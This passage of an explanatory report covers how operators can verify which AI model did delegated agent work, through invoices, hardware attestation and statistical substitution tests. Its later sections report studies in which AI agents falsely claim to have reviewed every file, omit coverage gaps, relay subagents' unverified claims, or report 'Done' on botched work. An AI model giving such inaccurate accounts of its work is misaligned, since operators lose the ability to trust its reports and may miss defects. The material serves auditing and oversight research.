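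Haiku accounted for 36.5% of calls but 2.3% of cost, so its share of the work also depends on the measure used. Call counts can overstate a cheap model's share, because a call that returns 32 tokens counts as much as one that writes a whole file. Cost understates it, because the model's tokens are priced lower. For a translation, where the output is the product, the share of output tokens from main and subagent calls is probably the best simple measure. For a search task, input tokens may be more informative.

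Mirin's figures come from one person's work on one day, so they can't show how often other users' calls went to Haiku. They also don't measure quality. Mirin thought exploration felt more thorough after the change to Sonnet, but called this impression subjective and noted that coding agents are hard to compare in a controlled test. Anthropic has since changed Explore's default model, so repeating the analysis today would probably find far fewer subagent calls on Haiku.

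The episode shows why an operator needs detailed records. Mirin noticed the Haiku calls only after setting up telemetry for another reason. Claude Code's built-in `/stats` command left out subagents' models, according to a bug report Mirin cites.

### Checking the bill

The operator can check the recorded model names against the invoice. Suppose an agent produces 10 million output tokens, and the strong model costs $10 per million and the cheap one $0.50. (These numbers are invented.) The strong model alone would cost $100, but the provider charges $71.50. If $T$ is the number of tokens in millions, $C$ the charge, and $p_S$ and $p_W$ the two prices, the cheap model's share of the tokens is

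$$x = \frac{p_S T - C}{(p_S - p_W)\,T} = \frac{100 - 71.50}{9.50 \times 10} = 0.30$$

The bill implies that 30% of the output tokens came from the cheap model. If the harness recorded 5%, either the records or the bill is wrong.

The calculation assumes that there were only two models. If the agent could also have used a third at $5 per million tokens, a bill of $71.50 could also have come from a job with 57% of its tokens on that model and none on the cheapest. A 28.5% volume discount would produce the same total with no downgrade. An invoice that lists tokens by model removes most of this ambiguity.

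Real bills also include charges for input and cached tokens, which the operator has to subtract first. In this example, an error of $5 in that subtraction moves the estimated share by about 5 percentage points. The output count should come from the provider as well. Providers often charge for reasoning that they don't show in full, so counting the tokens in the visible text undercounts the output.

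The cost that Claude Code logs is a poor substitute for the invoice. Anthropic describes it as an approximation and refers users elsewhere for official billing data. The harness presumably calculates it from the token counts and model name in its own records. If so, the cost would match the recorded model name even if that name were false.

A bill that is too low for the strong model suggests that a cheaper one did some of the work, but a bill for the full $100 doesn't rule that out. A reseller that runs the cheap model and charges the strong model's price keeps the $28.50, and the formula gives a share of zero. An agent service that charges a fixed price per task can also use a cheaper model without lowering the bill.

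Customers on a flat subscription have no per-token charges to check. Mirin points out that when Claude Code sends a subscriber's search to a cheaper model, Anthropic saves the money, whereas a customer who pays by the token gets a smaller bill. A subscriber's usage allowance might drain more slowly, as Willison's did, but that doesn't show which subtasks went to the cheaper model.

### Proof from hardware

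Records and bills both depend on the honesty of whoever produces them. Hardware attestation replaces some of that trust with a signature from the processor that runs the model. It uses chips that can isolate a program from the rest of the machine, such as recent Intel and AMD server processors combined with Nvidia's H100 or later data-centre GPUs. A typical check has four steps:

1. As the machine starts, it computes hashes of its firmware, operating system and serving software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes.
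2. The serving software computes a hash of the model's weights (its parameters) and refuses to load them if it doesn't match the expected value.
3. The customer sends a fresh random number. The processor signs a statement that contains this number, the hashes and an encryption key for the connection. The chip's manufacturer has certified the signing key.
4. The customer verifies the signature, compares the hashes with the expected ones, and sends requests that only the holder of the encryption key can read.

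The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old statement, and the encryption key ties the replies to the machine that signed it.

The customer still has to trust the chip manufacturers and the serving software. The signature will be valid even if that software forwards difficult requests to another server, so somebody has to read the code. Physical access is another weakness. In 2025, researchers extracted signing keys from up-to-date Intel servers by attaching inexpensive equipment to the memory. A reseller that owns its servers has that access and a financial reason to fake the result.

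Anyone can download an open-weight model and compute the expected hash of its weights. For a closed model, the customer has to rely on the provider's claim that a certain hash belongs to the model in the price list. Attestation can then show that the provider is serving the same file as last month, but not that the file is the advertised model.

By 2025, Microsoft and Google were renting out cloud machines with these features, and small companies such as Tinfoil and Phala were selling access to open-weight models on them. This makes attestation a realistic option for an operator who can use an open-weight worker. It is little help in finding out which Claude model ran a subagent, because Claude Code's request records contain no hardware signature.

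Attestation also covers only the requests that reach the attested service. Suppose an agent sends 2,800 of the 4,000 segments to an attested strong model and translates the other 1,200 with a cheap model elsewhere. Every signature will be valid, so to catch this the operator needs to get a signed reply for each segment and check that the signed text matches the finished file. That again requires a record of where each worker's output went.

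## Identifying the model from its behaviour

An operator who can't trust the records can use the output to help identify the model. Models differ in the words they tend to use, the tools they pick and the numbers they give when asked for a random one. An auditor can therefore compare a service's output with genuine output from the claimed model. Researchers designed most of these tests for services that sell access to one named model, so an operator needs to adapt them somewhat for work that an agent has delegated.

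### Substitution as a hypothesis test

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, state the problem as a hypothesis test. Let $P(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the claimed model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q(y\mid x)$ the same probability for the service. The null hypothesis is that the service is honest:

$$H_0:\quad Q(y\mid x)=P(y\mid x)\quad\text{for every prompt } x$$

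The auditor collects replies and rejects $H_0$ if the claimed model would be very unlikely to produce them. A good test has a low false-positive rate, meaning that it rarely rejects $H_0$ for an honest service, and high power, meaning that it usually rejects $H_0$ for a dishonest one.

A rejection shows that the service's replies differ from the claimed model's, but not why. The service may be running a cheaper model. Or it may be running the claimed model at a different temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, or running a quantized copy, which stores the model's parameters less precisely to save memory. A failure to reject doesn't prove that the service is running the claimed model, because the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference.

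### Comparing replies with genuine ones

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of replies to the same prompts, one from the service and one from a trusted copy of the model. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel $k(y,y')$, a function that scores how similar two replies are. Their kernel counts the positions at which both replies have the same token. For a single prompt,

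$$\text{MMD}=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}\,k(y,y')+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\;y'\sim Q}\,k(y,y')$$

The first two terms measure how similar each source's replies are to one another, and the last measures how similar one source's replies are to the other's. If both sources are the same model, the terms cancel to zero.

Suppose the prompt asks for the Spanish word for "pump". The claimed model answers *bomba* 80% of the time and *electrobomba* 20% of the time, and a substitute does the reverse. If each answer counts as one token, two replies from the same model match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while one from each model match with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.72.

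The MMD between two samples is rarely exactly zero, even when both come from the same model. To estimate how large it might be by chance, the auditor can shuffle the labels "service" and "reference" many times and recalculate the MMD after each shuffle. The service fails the test if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give an MMD at least as large as the original.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect copies of a model that Gao and colleagues had quantized or watermarked. In a separate experiment, it detected every swap between two different models, except within the Llama family. It distinguished the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from the 70-billion-parameter version with 75% power. The Llama result is more relevant to delegation, because a lead model often passes subtasks to a cheaper model from the same developer.

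Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published model. The size of the discrepancy was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on a programming benchmark ($R^2$ = 0.39), so an operator still needs a paired comparison to know whether the quality of the work suffered.

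The test in Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, needs only one reply per prompt from the service. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and generates many replies to each prompt, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying a model's output. Each reply gets a score that depends on how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens its own tokens appear. If $s_i$ is the score of the service's reply to prompt $i$ and $s_{ij}$ are the scores of the $m$ local replies, the service's reply has the rank

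$$r_i=\frac1m\Big(\#\{j:s_{ij}<s_i\}+U_i\;\#\{j:s_{ij}=s_i\}\Big)$$

where $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. An honest service's reply is equally likely to land anywhere among the local ones, so its ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Over 100 prompts, about ten ranks should be above 0.9. If 30 are, the service's word choices are unusual for the claimed model. The Cramér–von Mises test measures the departure from an even spread over $n$ prompts, where $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest rank:

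$$\omega^2=\frac{1}{12n}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\frac{2i-1}{2n}-r_{(i)}\Big)^2$$

Zhu and colleagues found that their test had more power than MMD in every situation they tried, given the same number of calls to the service. But the auditor needs the claimed model's weights to calculate the scores, so the test suits open-weight models and can't audit a service that claims to run Claude Opus. Model Equality Testing can audit such a service if the auditor buys the reference replies from Anthropic.

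### Why software tests looked unreliable in 2025

Cai and colleagues tested existing methods on quantized copies of models and on services that mix two models, with discouraging results. One method trains a classifier to recognise a model's style. In earlier work, such classifiers told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger models from smaller ones in the same series with about 80%. When Cai and colleagues used them to tell a model from its quantized copy, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

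Asking the model what it is didn't work either, because the answers named a family and a developer at best and were almost never right about the model's size. On the larger Llama models, the MMD test sometimes detected a service that always used a quantized copy. But when the copy supplied only 20% of the replies, the test rejected the service about 5% of the time, the same rate expected for a service that never used the copy.

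Log-probabilities, which give the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote, were the strongest signal, but they varied with the graphics processor and software version. Some providers, including Anthropic, did not return them. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test was reliable against a determined provider, and that hardware attestation was the most robust option.

Many of those failures involve a quantized copy of the right model, which is hard to detect but fairly harmless. On the MMLU exam, the original Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% and its quantized copy 77.8%. Replacing Opus with Haiku is a much larger change and should be easier to detect. The failure on mixtures matters more for delegation, because a cheaper model often does only part of the job. Several later tests address this failure.

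### Watching a service for changes

An auditor without a trusted copy of the model can use the service's own earlier replies as the reference, as Gao and colleagues suggest for their test. The test can then show whether the service has changed since then, but not whether it was running the claimed model to begin with.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) mentions two other tests, both by Chauvin and colleagues. One of them, log-probability tracking, checks for shifts in the average log-probability of a single token, so it works only if the provider returns log-probabilities.

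The other test needs only text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where the model gives almost equal probability to two next tokens. At a very low temperature, a model nearly always picks the likelier token, even if its lead is tiny. A slight change to the model can make the other token likelier and so change the visible answer. An operator could send a few such prompts every day and investigate when the answers change. An ordinary update or a new server might also change them, so a changed answer justifies a fuller test but doesn't establish substitution.

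### Estimating how much a cheaper model did

Zhang, Zhang and Qin's test, IRIS, estimates what fraction of a service's requests goes to a substitute model, which they call dilution. The auditor repeatedly asks the service for a random number or a short random string. Models are bad at producing random output, and each model's output is skewed in its own way. A classifier trained on known models marks a reply as a "tell" if it would be unusual for the model the service claims to use.

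Let $\alpha$ be the share of the claimed model's replies that are tells and $q$ the share of the substitute's. If the service sends a fraction $\varepsilon$ of requests to the substitute, the expected share of tells is $(1-\varepsilon)\alpha+\varepsilon q$. Setting this equal to the observed share $\hat f$ and solving gives

$$\hat\varepsilon=\frac{\hat f-\alpha}{q-\alpha}$$

Suppose that tells make up 5% of the claimed model's replies, 65% of the substitute's and 23% of the service's. The estimated fraction of replies that come from the substitute is then (0.23 − 0.05) / (0.65 − 0.05) = 30%. An auditor who doesn't know which model the substitute is can set $q$ to 1, its highest possible value, which gives a lower bound of 19%.

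Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS on mixtures they made from real replies of 17 commercial models. With 80 requests and a substitute that answered 30% of them, IRIS had an average power of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.017. When the substitute was a model IRIS already knew, the estimated fraction of requests it answered was off by about 4 percentage points.

The power figure covers 218 of the 272 pairs of models. Zhang and colleagues left out the other 54 because the two models' replies were too hard to tell apart, in some cases because the models were closely related, such as two versions of GPT-4. An operator who suspects that Haiku did some of Sonnet's work may therefore have a pair on which IRIS is weak. Halving the fraction roughly doubles the number of requests the auditor needs if the models are easy to distinguish, and quadruples it if they are similar.

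*API-TAIL* (2026), from the routing company TokenRhythm Technologies, uses ordinary requests instead of random strings. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising each of the service's replies would be for it. Let $s_t$ be the surprisal of token $t$, which is the negative logarithm of its probability, and let $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ be the mean and variance of the surprisal that the model itself would produce at that point. The score of the whole reply is

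$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

A typical reply scores around 0, and a score above 3 is rare. Honest services use different temperatures and other settings, which tend to move all the scores together, so the test first finds the temperature at which the scores average zero. If a substitute model wrote a few of the replies, those should still stand out. The test counts the replies that score above 3 and compares that count with the highest count an honest service would be likely to produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

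TokenRhythm tested 26 honest endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B and found a maximum false-alarm rate of 6.9%. It then mixed in replies from other models, about 20 in every 200. The test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 settings, and the median was 99%.

All three exceptions involved Qwen3.6-27B, the predecessor of the claimed model. In one, the replies came from the developer's own platform at its default settings, and the test never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests. When another provider served the same model, also at default settings, the detection rate was 69% with 200 requests. The way a provider runs the substitute can therefore matter as much as which model it is.

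*API-TAIL* also compares the test with Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test on short replies. TokenRhythm itself adapted those two tests to tolerate the same range of honest settings, and neither then detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests. Another adaptation might do better. Like the rank-based test, API-TAIL requires the claimed model's weights.

### Honest providers that add instructions

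A provider can place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of each customer's request. These instructions change the wording of the replies even though the model is the same. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) scanned 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. They found that 44% departed from the model's official prompt format, and some of these added hidden instructions.

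To measure how system prompts affect audits, the researchers changed only the system prompt on five small open-weight models. They tried a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The weights never changed, so every rejection was a false positive. Model Equality Testing rejected 10 of the 15 model-prompt combinations, including three of the five that added only a space. The rank-based test rejected eight.

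Whether these are errors depends on what the auditor wants to know. Both tests check whether two distributions of text are equal, and the system prompt made them unequal. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which presents another test for resellers, counts a false positive only when the endpoint serves the claimed model under the reference configuration, so a rejection caused by an added system prompt does not count towards the false-positive rate. But a customer who takes such a rejection as proof of a cheaper model would still be accusing an honest provider.

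Wang and colleagues' alternative, also called AgentProv, ignores the wording and looks at which tools the model calls. Each of its 20 tasks offers several tools that would do the job equally well, such as three ways to create a calendar entry. The auditor gives each task to the service and to a trusted copy of the model 50 times, in a random order of tools, and counts how often each one picks each tool. If $\varphi_k^R$ and $\varphi_k^S$ are the lists of frequencies for task $k$ from the reference and the service, the test statistic is

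$$T=\sum_{k=1}^{20}\big\|\varphi_k^R-\varphi_k^S\big\|^2$$

The auditor shuffles the labels, as in Model Equality Testing, to see how large $T$ could be by chance.

AgentProv rejected only one of the 15 combinations with an altered system prompt. It also distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models and all 36 pairs of nine closed OpenAI models. An audit takes 1,000 requests and costs less than $1 at typical prices.

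Wang and colleagues also ran a less controlled comparison on nine OpenRouter endpoints. AgentProv accepted seven, the rank-based test accepted two, and Model Equality Testing accepted one. Five of the nine endpoints charged for more input tokens than the auditor had sent, which suggests a hidden system prompt, and Model Equality Testing rejected all five. That fits the explanation that added instructions caused the rejections, but the researchers could not find out which models the providers were running.

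AgentProv is much weaker when a service mixes models. In both model pairs tested, it accepted a service in which the cheaper model answered half of the requests.

### Conversations with more than one author

All of these tests compare the service with a reference that the auditor usually collects in new conversations. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that this comparison fails in long conversations, because a model that continues another model's conversation takes on that model's style.

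Tian trained a classifier to recognise several models by their writing. When Haiku had written the whole conversation, the classifier identified 87% of its replies as not Sonnet's. This fell to 54% when Sonnet had written the first four replies and Haiku wrote the fifth. The corresponding rate fell from 97% to 72% when DeepSeek continued after Sonnet, but only from 97% to 94% when GPT-6 Luna continued after GPT-6.1 Sol.

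The cause seems to be style more than content. When Tian rewrote the earlier replies in the style of a third model, the next reply became more like that model's. Training the classifier on conversations that had switched models partway through raised its detection of Haiku only to 62%.

Questions that ask for a random number, like those in IRIS, still detected every substitute, but they also flagged honest models, because a long conversation changes a model's "random" choices. Google's Gemma-3-27B gave 3 as its random digit 94% of the time in new conversations, but in long ones it gave 7 in 77% of cases. When the threshold was set using new conversations, these questions flagged the honest Gemma in every long conversation and the honest Sonnet in 28% of them. Model Equality Testing rejected each of the nine honest models Tian tried in 55% to 100% of repetitions.

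Tian's solution, LINEUP, gives the reference the same history. At each turn that the auditor wants to check, they send the whole conversation so far to the official version of the claimed model $m$ times. A score measures how much each reply resembles the claimed model's writing. Let $a_t$ be the number of official replies at turn $t$ that score lower than the service's reply, and $b_t$ the number that tie with it. The service's reply then has the rank

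$$u_t=\frac{a_t+V\,(b_t+1)}{m+1}$$

where $V$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the service is honest, its reply is just one more sample from the same model with the same history, so $u_t$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. This holds for any score, although a poor score will rarely detect a substitute. The auditor combines $k$ turns with Fisher's statistic,

$$F=-2\sum_{t=1}^{k}\ln u_t$$

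and rejects the service if $F$ exceeds the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom.

With four official replies per turn, the service's reply gets a $u_t$ between 0 and 0.2 if it is the least Sonnet-like of the five. An honest service's reply will come last at any given turn one time in five, so coming last once proves nothing. But it will come last at four turns in a row in only one of 625 conversations. If $u_t$ is 0.1 each time, $F$ is 18.4, which is above the threshold of 15.5.

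In tests on Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with three possible substitutes for each, LINEUP detected 81% of substituted conversations after four turns. Its false-positive rate was 0.056. The 16 official replies for Sonnet cost about $0.45. A variant that uses an MMD statistic and a neural classifier's numerical representations of the text detected every substitution, with a false-positive rate of 0.05.

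The reliability of a rejection also depends on how common substitution is. If 5 of 100 conversations involve a substitute, LINEUP will flag about four of those and about five of the other 95, so more than half of the flags will be false alarms. If the auditor repeats the test on flagged services and the two results are independent, about nine in ten of the services that fail twice will have used a substitute.

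LINEUP needs access to the official model, with the same settings and at about the same time as the service being tested. In an earlier trial in which two to four days passed between the service's replies and the official ones, it wrongly rejected 3 of 24 genuine Sonnet conversations. It also detects substitution less often when the substitute writes only some of the replies. In Tian's tests on open-weight models, after eight turns it detected every conversation in which the substitute had written all the replies, about 78% when each reply had a 50% chance of coming from the substitute, and about 35% when the chance was 25%.

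### What an operator can test inside an agent

These tests assume that the suspected model wrote the text the auditor is testing. In a delegated job, the worker may have done the research while the lead model wrote the whole answer. The provider may also have labelled the worker correctly. If Opus starts a Haiku subagent and Anthropic supplies Haiku, an audit of Anthropic's service will correctly find that it supplied the requested model, but the operator still won't know that Haiku did the work.

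The operator therefore has to test something that the worker itself produced. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, show that an agent's actions can identify its model. Their method, LIDAR, gives a coding agent three small tasks, each in two versions:

- a bug to fix, with or without an instruction to run the tests;
- a bug to fix where the first test run works normally or fails with a temporary error;
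- a function to change where the supplied tests agree with the user's instructions or contradict them.

LIDAR turns the six runs into 272 measurements, such as whether the agent checked its work after the last edit and whether it investigated the temporary error or just tried again. It then compares them with those from earlier runs by known models. Across 24 models and three harnesses, it identified the model correctly 91% to 99% of the time. When the audit included models with no earlier runs on record, its balanced accuracy, which gives known and unknown models equal weight, was about 80%.

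Wang and colleagues had to build separate references for each harness, because the same model can act differently in different software. A subagent has its own instructions and tools, so it would probably need its own references too.

None of these studies tried to identify a worker from the output of an agent that had delegated part of a real job, so the suggestions in the table are inferences from the experiments above.

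| What the operator has | Who wrote it | Possible test | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer | The lead model, perhaps reusing the worker's words | None that is likely to be reliable | Inference |
| The worker's raw report | The worker | Rank it among reports that the expected model writes from the same brief and tool results | Inference from LINEUP |
| Files the worker saved | The worker, until the lead model edits them | The same, applied to unedited passages | Inference from LINEUP |
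| The worker's tool calls | The worker | Compare them with the habits of known models | LIDAR and AgentProv, which used set tasks |

A translation job is one of the better cases, because a lead model may copy most of the worker's segments into the finished file unchanged. The operator could take 20 long segments from one worker's block and have the strong model translate each of them four times. Each request should include the original brief and the worker's translations of the preceding segments, so that the strong model has the same history as the worker. Scoring would require a classifier that can tell the two models' Spanish apart, and the operator might need to train one. Short segments would be of little use, because there are only a few good ways to translate a sentence like "Turn off the pump", and both models may choose the same one.

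Testing one block at a time should also avoid the test's weakness on files that mix output from different models. If a cheap model translated one block of 500 segments in a 4,000-segment file, its output would be only an eighth of the file but the whole of that block. An operator who doesn't know where the blocks begin could test every group of 100 segments. But with 40 groups and a 5% false-positive rate, about two would fail by chance even if no cheap model was used, so the operator would need a stricter threshold for each group.

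Tool calls from ordinary work are harder to use. AgentProv repeats 20 tasks 50 times each, and LIDAR uses tasks that its designers chose because models handle them differently. A worker that fixes one bug may make dozens of tool calls, but each comes in a new situation for which the operator has no reference behaviour to compare. The operator could instead give LIDAR's tasks to a subagent, but this would only show how that subagent's model behaves on the day of the test. It would not identify the model that did last week's work, because the lead model can choose a different one each time.

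Tian's results suggest that any test of style could also misidentify the model, because the lead model and the worker may each pick up some of the other's style from reading the brief and the report. A final answer that sounds like Haiku could therefore be Opus's own work. The effect may be weaker for briefs and reports than in the conversations Tian studied, where one model continued another's replies. The one trial with an agent-style prompt in *Contagious Fingerprints* didn't settle this, because the models' tools never ran and only 1% of the replies tried to call one.

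An operator who can get a worker's raw report can usually find the model's name in the same log, so they would mainly use the test to check that name. Someone who buys a finished translation needs the test more, but has less material to run it on. They can ask the seller for the worker's original files, but would have to trust that the seller hadn't altered them.

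## What agents disclose, and who answers for the result

The buyer of a finished translation could also ask the agent which models worked on it. The agent may not have this information, because the harness sometimes picks the worker's model. Even when the facts are in an agent's context, its account of its work is often false.

### How agents describe their own reviews

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review jobs: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of cloud infrastructure settings (100 files), a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files), a review of mathematical proofs (240 files) and a plan for a software team's next few weeks of work (519 documents). Each prompt asked for a short brief and an account of what the agent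 had covered, and none encouraged the agent to lie.

Eight commercial models ran in their developers' own harnesses, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code. That left 1,140 runs.

To find out what an agent had read, the researchers listed the lines in each file that appeared in no other file. A file counted as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in the output of a tool call made by the lead model or a subagent. This standard is generous, because a 100-line file could count as touched when the agent had seen only one line. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each incomplete review's final report with the list of untouched files. When the researchers repeated each of these judgements eight times, all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases.

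| Model | Runs | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Grok 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100 | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
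| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |
| All | 1,140 | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

In 67.9% of runs, the agents left at least one file untouched. In 80.4% of those 774 incomplete reviews, the agent misled the reader, either by falsely claiming full coverage (52.8%) or by not mentioning the gap (27.5%). The rate ranged from 59% for Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

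Sonnet 5 falsely reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full, when it had opened only one. Other reports were misleading without stating anything false. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote, accurately, that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had seen the contents of only 136.

A claim of full coverage was therefore poor evidence that a review was complete. Even if all 366 complete reviews came with such a claim, it would have been true in only 366 of 775 cases, or 47%. An admission of incomplete coverage was much more useful. In one report, Opus 5 said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder the main gap.

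The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each job. Reviews that touched every file missed 32% of them, silent reviews missed 42%, and reviews that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58%. Reviews that admitted a gap missed the most, 77%, but their readers had a warning. The groups contain different mixtures of jobs, so these differences don't come only from how much the agents read.

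The rates probably don't apply to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

### Reviews with and without subagents

In a second experiment, six Claude and GPT models did the same five jobs with instructions either to give substantial parts of the work to subagents or to do everything themselves. Each model did each job 20 times under each instruction, for 1,200 runs in total.

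| Result | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews that misled the reader | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |
| Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap | 66 (19.3%) | 12 (6.2%) |

With subagents, the share of all reports that misled the reader fell from 46% to 31%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents increase coverage but don't improve honesty, which is right for the incomplete reviews. But an operator who receives a report doesn't know whether the review was complete, so the share across all reports is the relevant one. Banning subagents to get more honest reviews would have led to more misleading reports and more missed defects.

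The rise from 80.7% to 93.8% doesn't prove that delegation makes models less honest either. Subagents turned many incomplete reviews into complete ones, and those that remained incomplete may be the kind in which models seldom disclose gaps.

Another possible explanation is that the lead model sees only its workers' reports, so it can repeat a false claim with nothing in its context to contradict it. The Claude results partly fit this explanation. When Claude models worked alone, all their misleading reports contained an explicit false claim. With subagents, they didn't mention the gap in 18 of their 85 incomplete reviews. But OverclaimBench combines what the lead model and its subagents read, so it can't show whether a false account began with the worker or the lead model.

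### From false coverage to undisclosed downgrades

OverclaimBench measures whether agents misreport which files they read, not which model read them, so applying it to undisclosed model downgrades is an inference.

An agent that doesn't mention 85 unread files, even though the user asked what it covered, may also not volunteer that it passed a subtask to a cheaper model. Both are facts about how the agent worked that a reader can't see in the finished product.

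The worker's model, though, is a much simpler fact than a list of 221 files. If the lead model chose Haiku, the name is in its own tool call. Some agents also volunteer that they delegated. Smyth and colleagues reprint three reports by Fable 5 from runs with subagents, and all three mention the subagents. One describes "six parallel line-by-line reviews", and another lists the parts of the infrastructure that it gave to a search agent. None of the quoted passages includes the name of the subagents' model. The researchers picked these reports as clear examples of complete reviews, so the reports don't show how often agents disclose delegation.

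Researchers could easily test disclosure directly by giving agents a job in which some workers run on a cheap model, then varying what they ask the agents to report. One group would get no question about the method, a second would have to describe how they did the work, and a third would have to list the model used for every subtask. Researchers could then check the agents' accounts against the harness's call records. Until someone runs such a test, an operator should treat "Haiku translated segments 1 to 500" as useful information and "I did it all myself" as unverified.

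### Claims that pass from worker to lead model

A lead model can mislead the operator by repeating a worker's claims without checking them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety document published with the model in July, mentions this problem. Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the section on Opus 5's behaviour with the company's internal discussions. Mythos wrote that the draft didn't cover how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, and that internal reports and "preliminary measurements" suggested Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and said it planned to analyse work with subagents in future. It didn't publish the measurements, so how often this happens is unknown.

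Anthropic tests for a related fault, false claims that a task is complete. In its audit, one model probes another in about 3,200 simulated sessions, and a third scores the behaviour. Opus 5 misled users about as often as earlier Claude models, or less often. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the newer model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. Anthropic warns that the audit's scores are mainly useful for comparing models. They don't show an operator how often to expect a false report. On OverclaimBench, Opus 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 36 of 100 runs.

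Workers' claims need checking even in ordinary programming. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) describes a system in which agents announced to each other that they had fixed a fault. The researchers checked ten of these announcements to see whether the code named in each one existed and whether the program used it. Four failed. In two of the four, the fix wasn't in the named file, but the check didn't show whether the agent had changed the wrong file or written the wrong name. Ten claims are too few to estimate a general rate. False claims are dangerous because another agent may read "fixed" and drop its own precautions.

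A report can also be accurate except about the one step that matters. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." It had uploaded the code to the wrong branch (a separate line of development), so the people waiting for the change never received it. A lead model that checked only the test results would have accepted the report.

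### Should an agent have to list its helpers?

One view is that whoever delivers the work is responsible for it and doesn't need to say who helped. An architect's customers don't usually ask which junior drew the staircase, but the architect has to fix it if it's wrong. On this view, listing the models would distract from the result, since a cheap model's work can be as good as a strong one's. Disclosure could also weaken the seller's responsibility, because a seller who had disclosed using Haiku might tell an unhappy customer, "You knew what you were getting."

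The opposing view is that the operator chose a model, and often paid for it, because of what was at stake. The operator needs to know which model did the work to decide how much to check and how far to rely on the result. A seller's promise to correct mistakes helps only after somebody has found one.

In the translation job, the first view works well if someone competent reads every segment before publication, because that reader will correct the bad segments whichever model wrote them. Disclosure then has little effect on quality, though it may still matter for billing.

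It works badly if the buyer doesn't read Spanish. The buyer may not discover that 15 minutes has become 50 until a pump burns out, and correcting the sentence for free won't pay for the pump. A seller who also covered the damage would have a strong reason to choose a suitable model and check its work, and the buyer would need the list less. Without that promise, the list is valuable because it shows where to look, which makes an audit much cheaper.

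A security review makes a stronger case for disclosure, because a careful review and a careless one can produce the same page: "No serious problems found." Suppose there is a probability $p$ that a program contains a serious flaw, and that a review finds such a flaw with probability $d$. If the review never raises a false alarm, the probability that a flaw remains after a clean report is

$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{1-p\,d}$$

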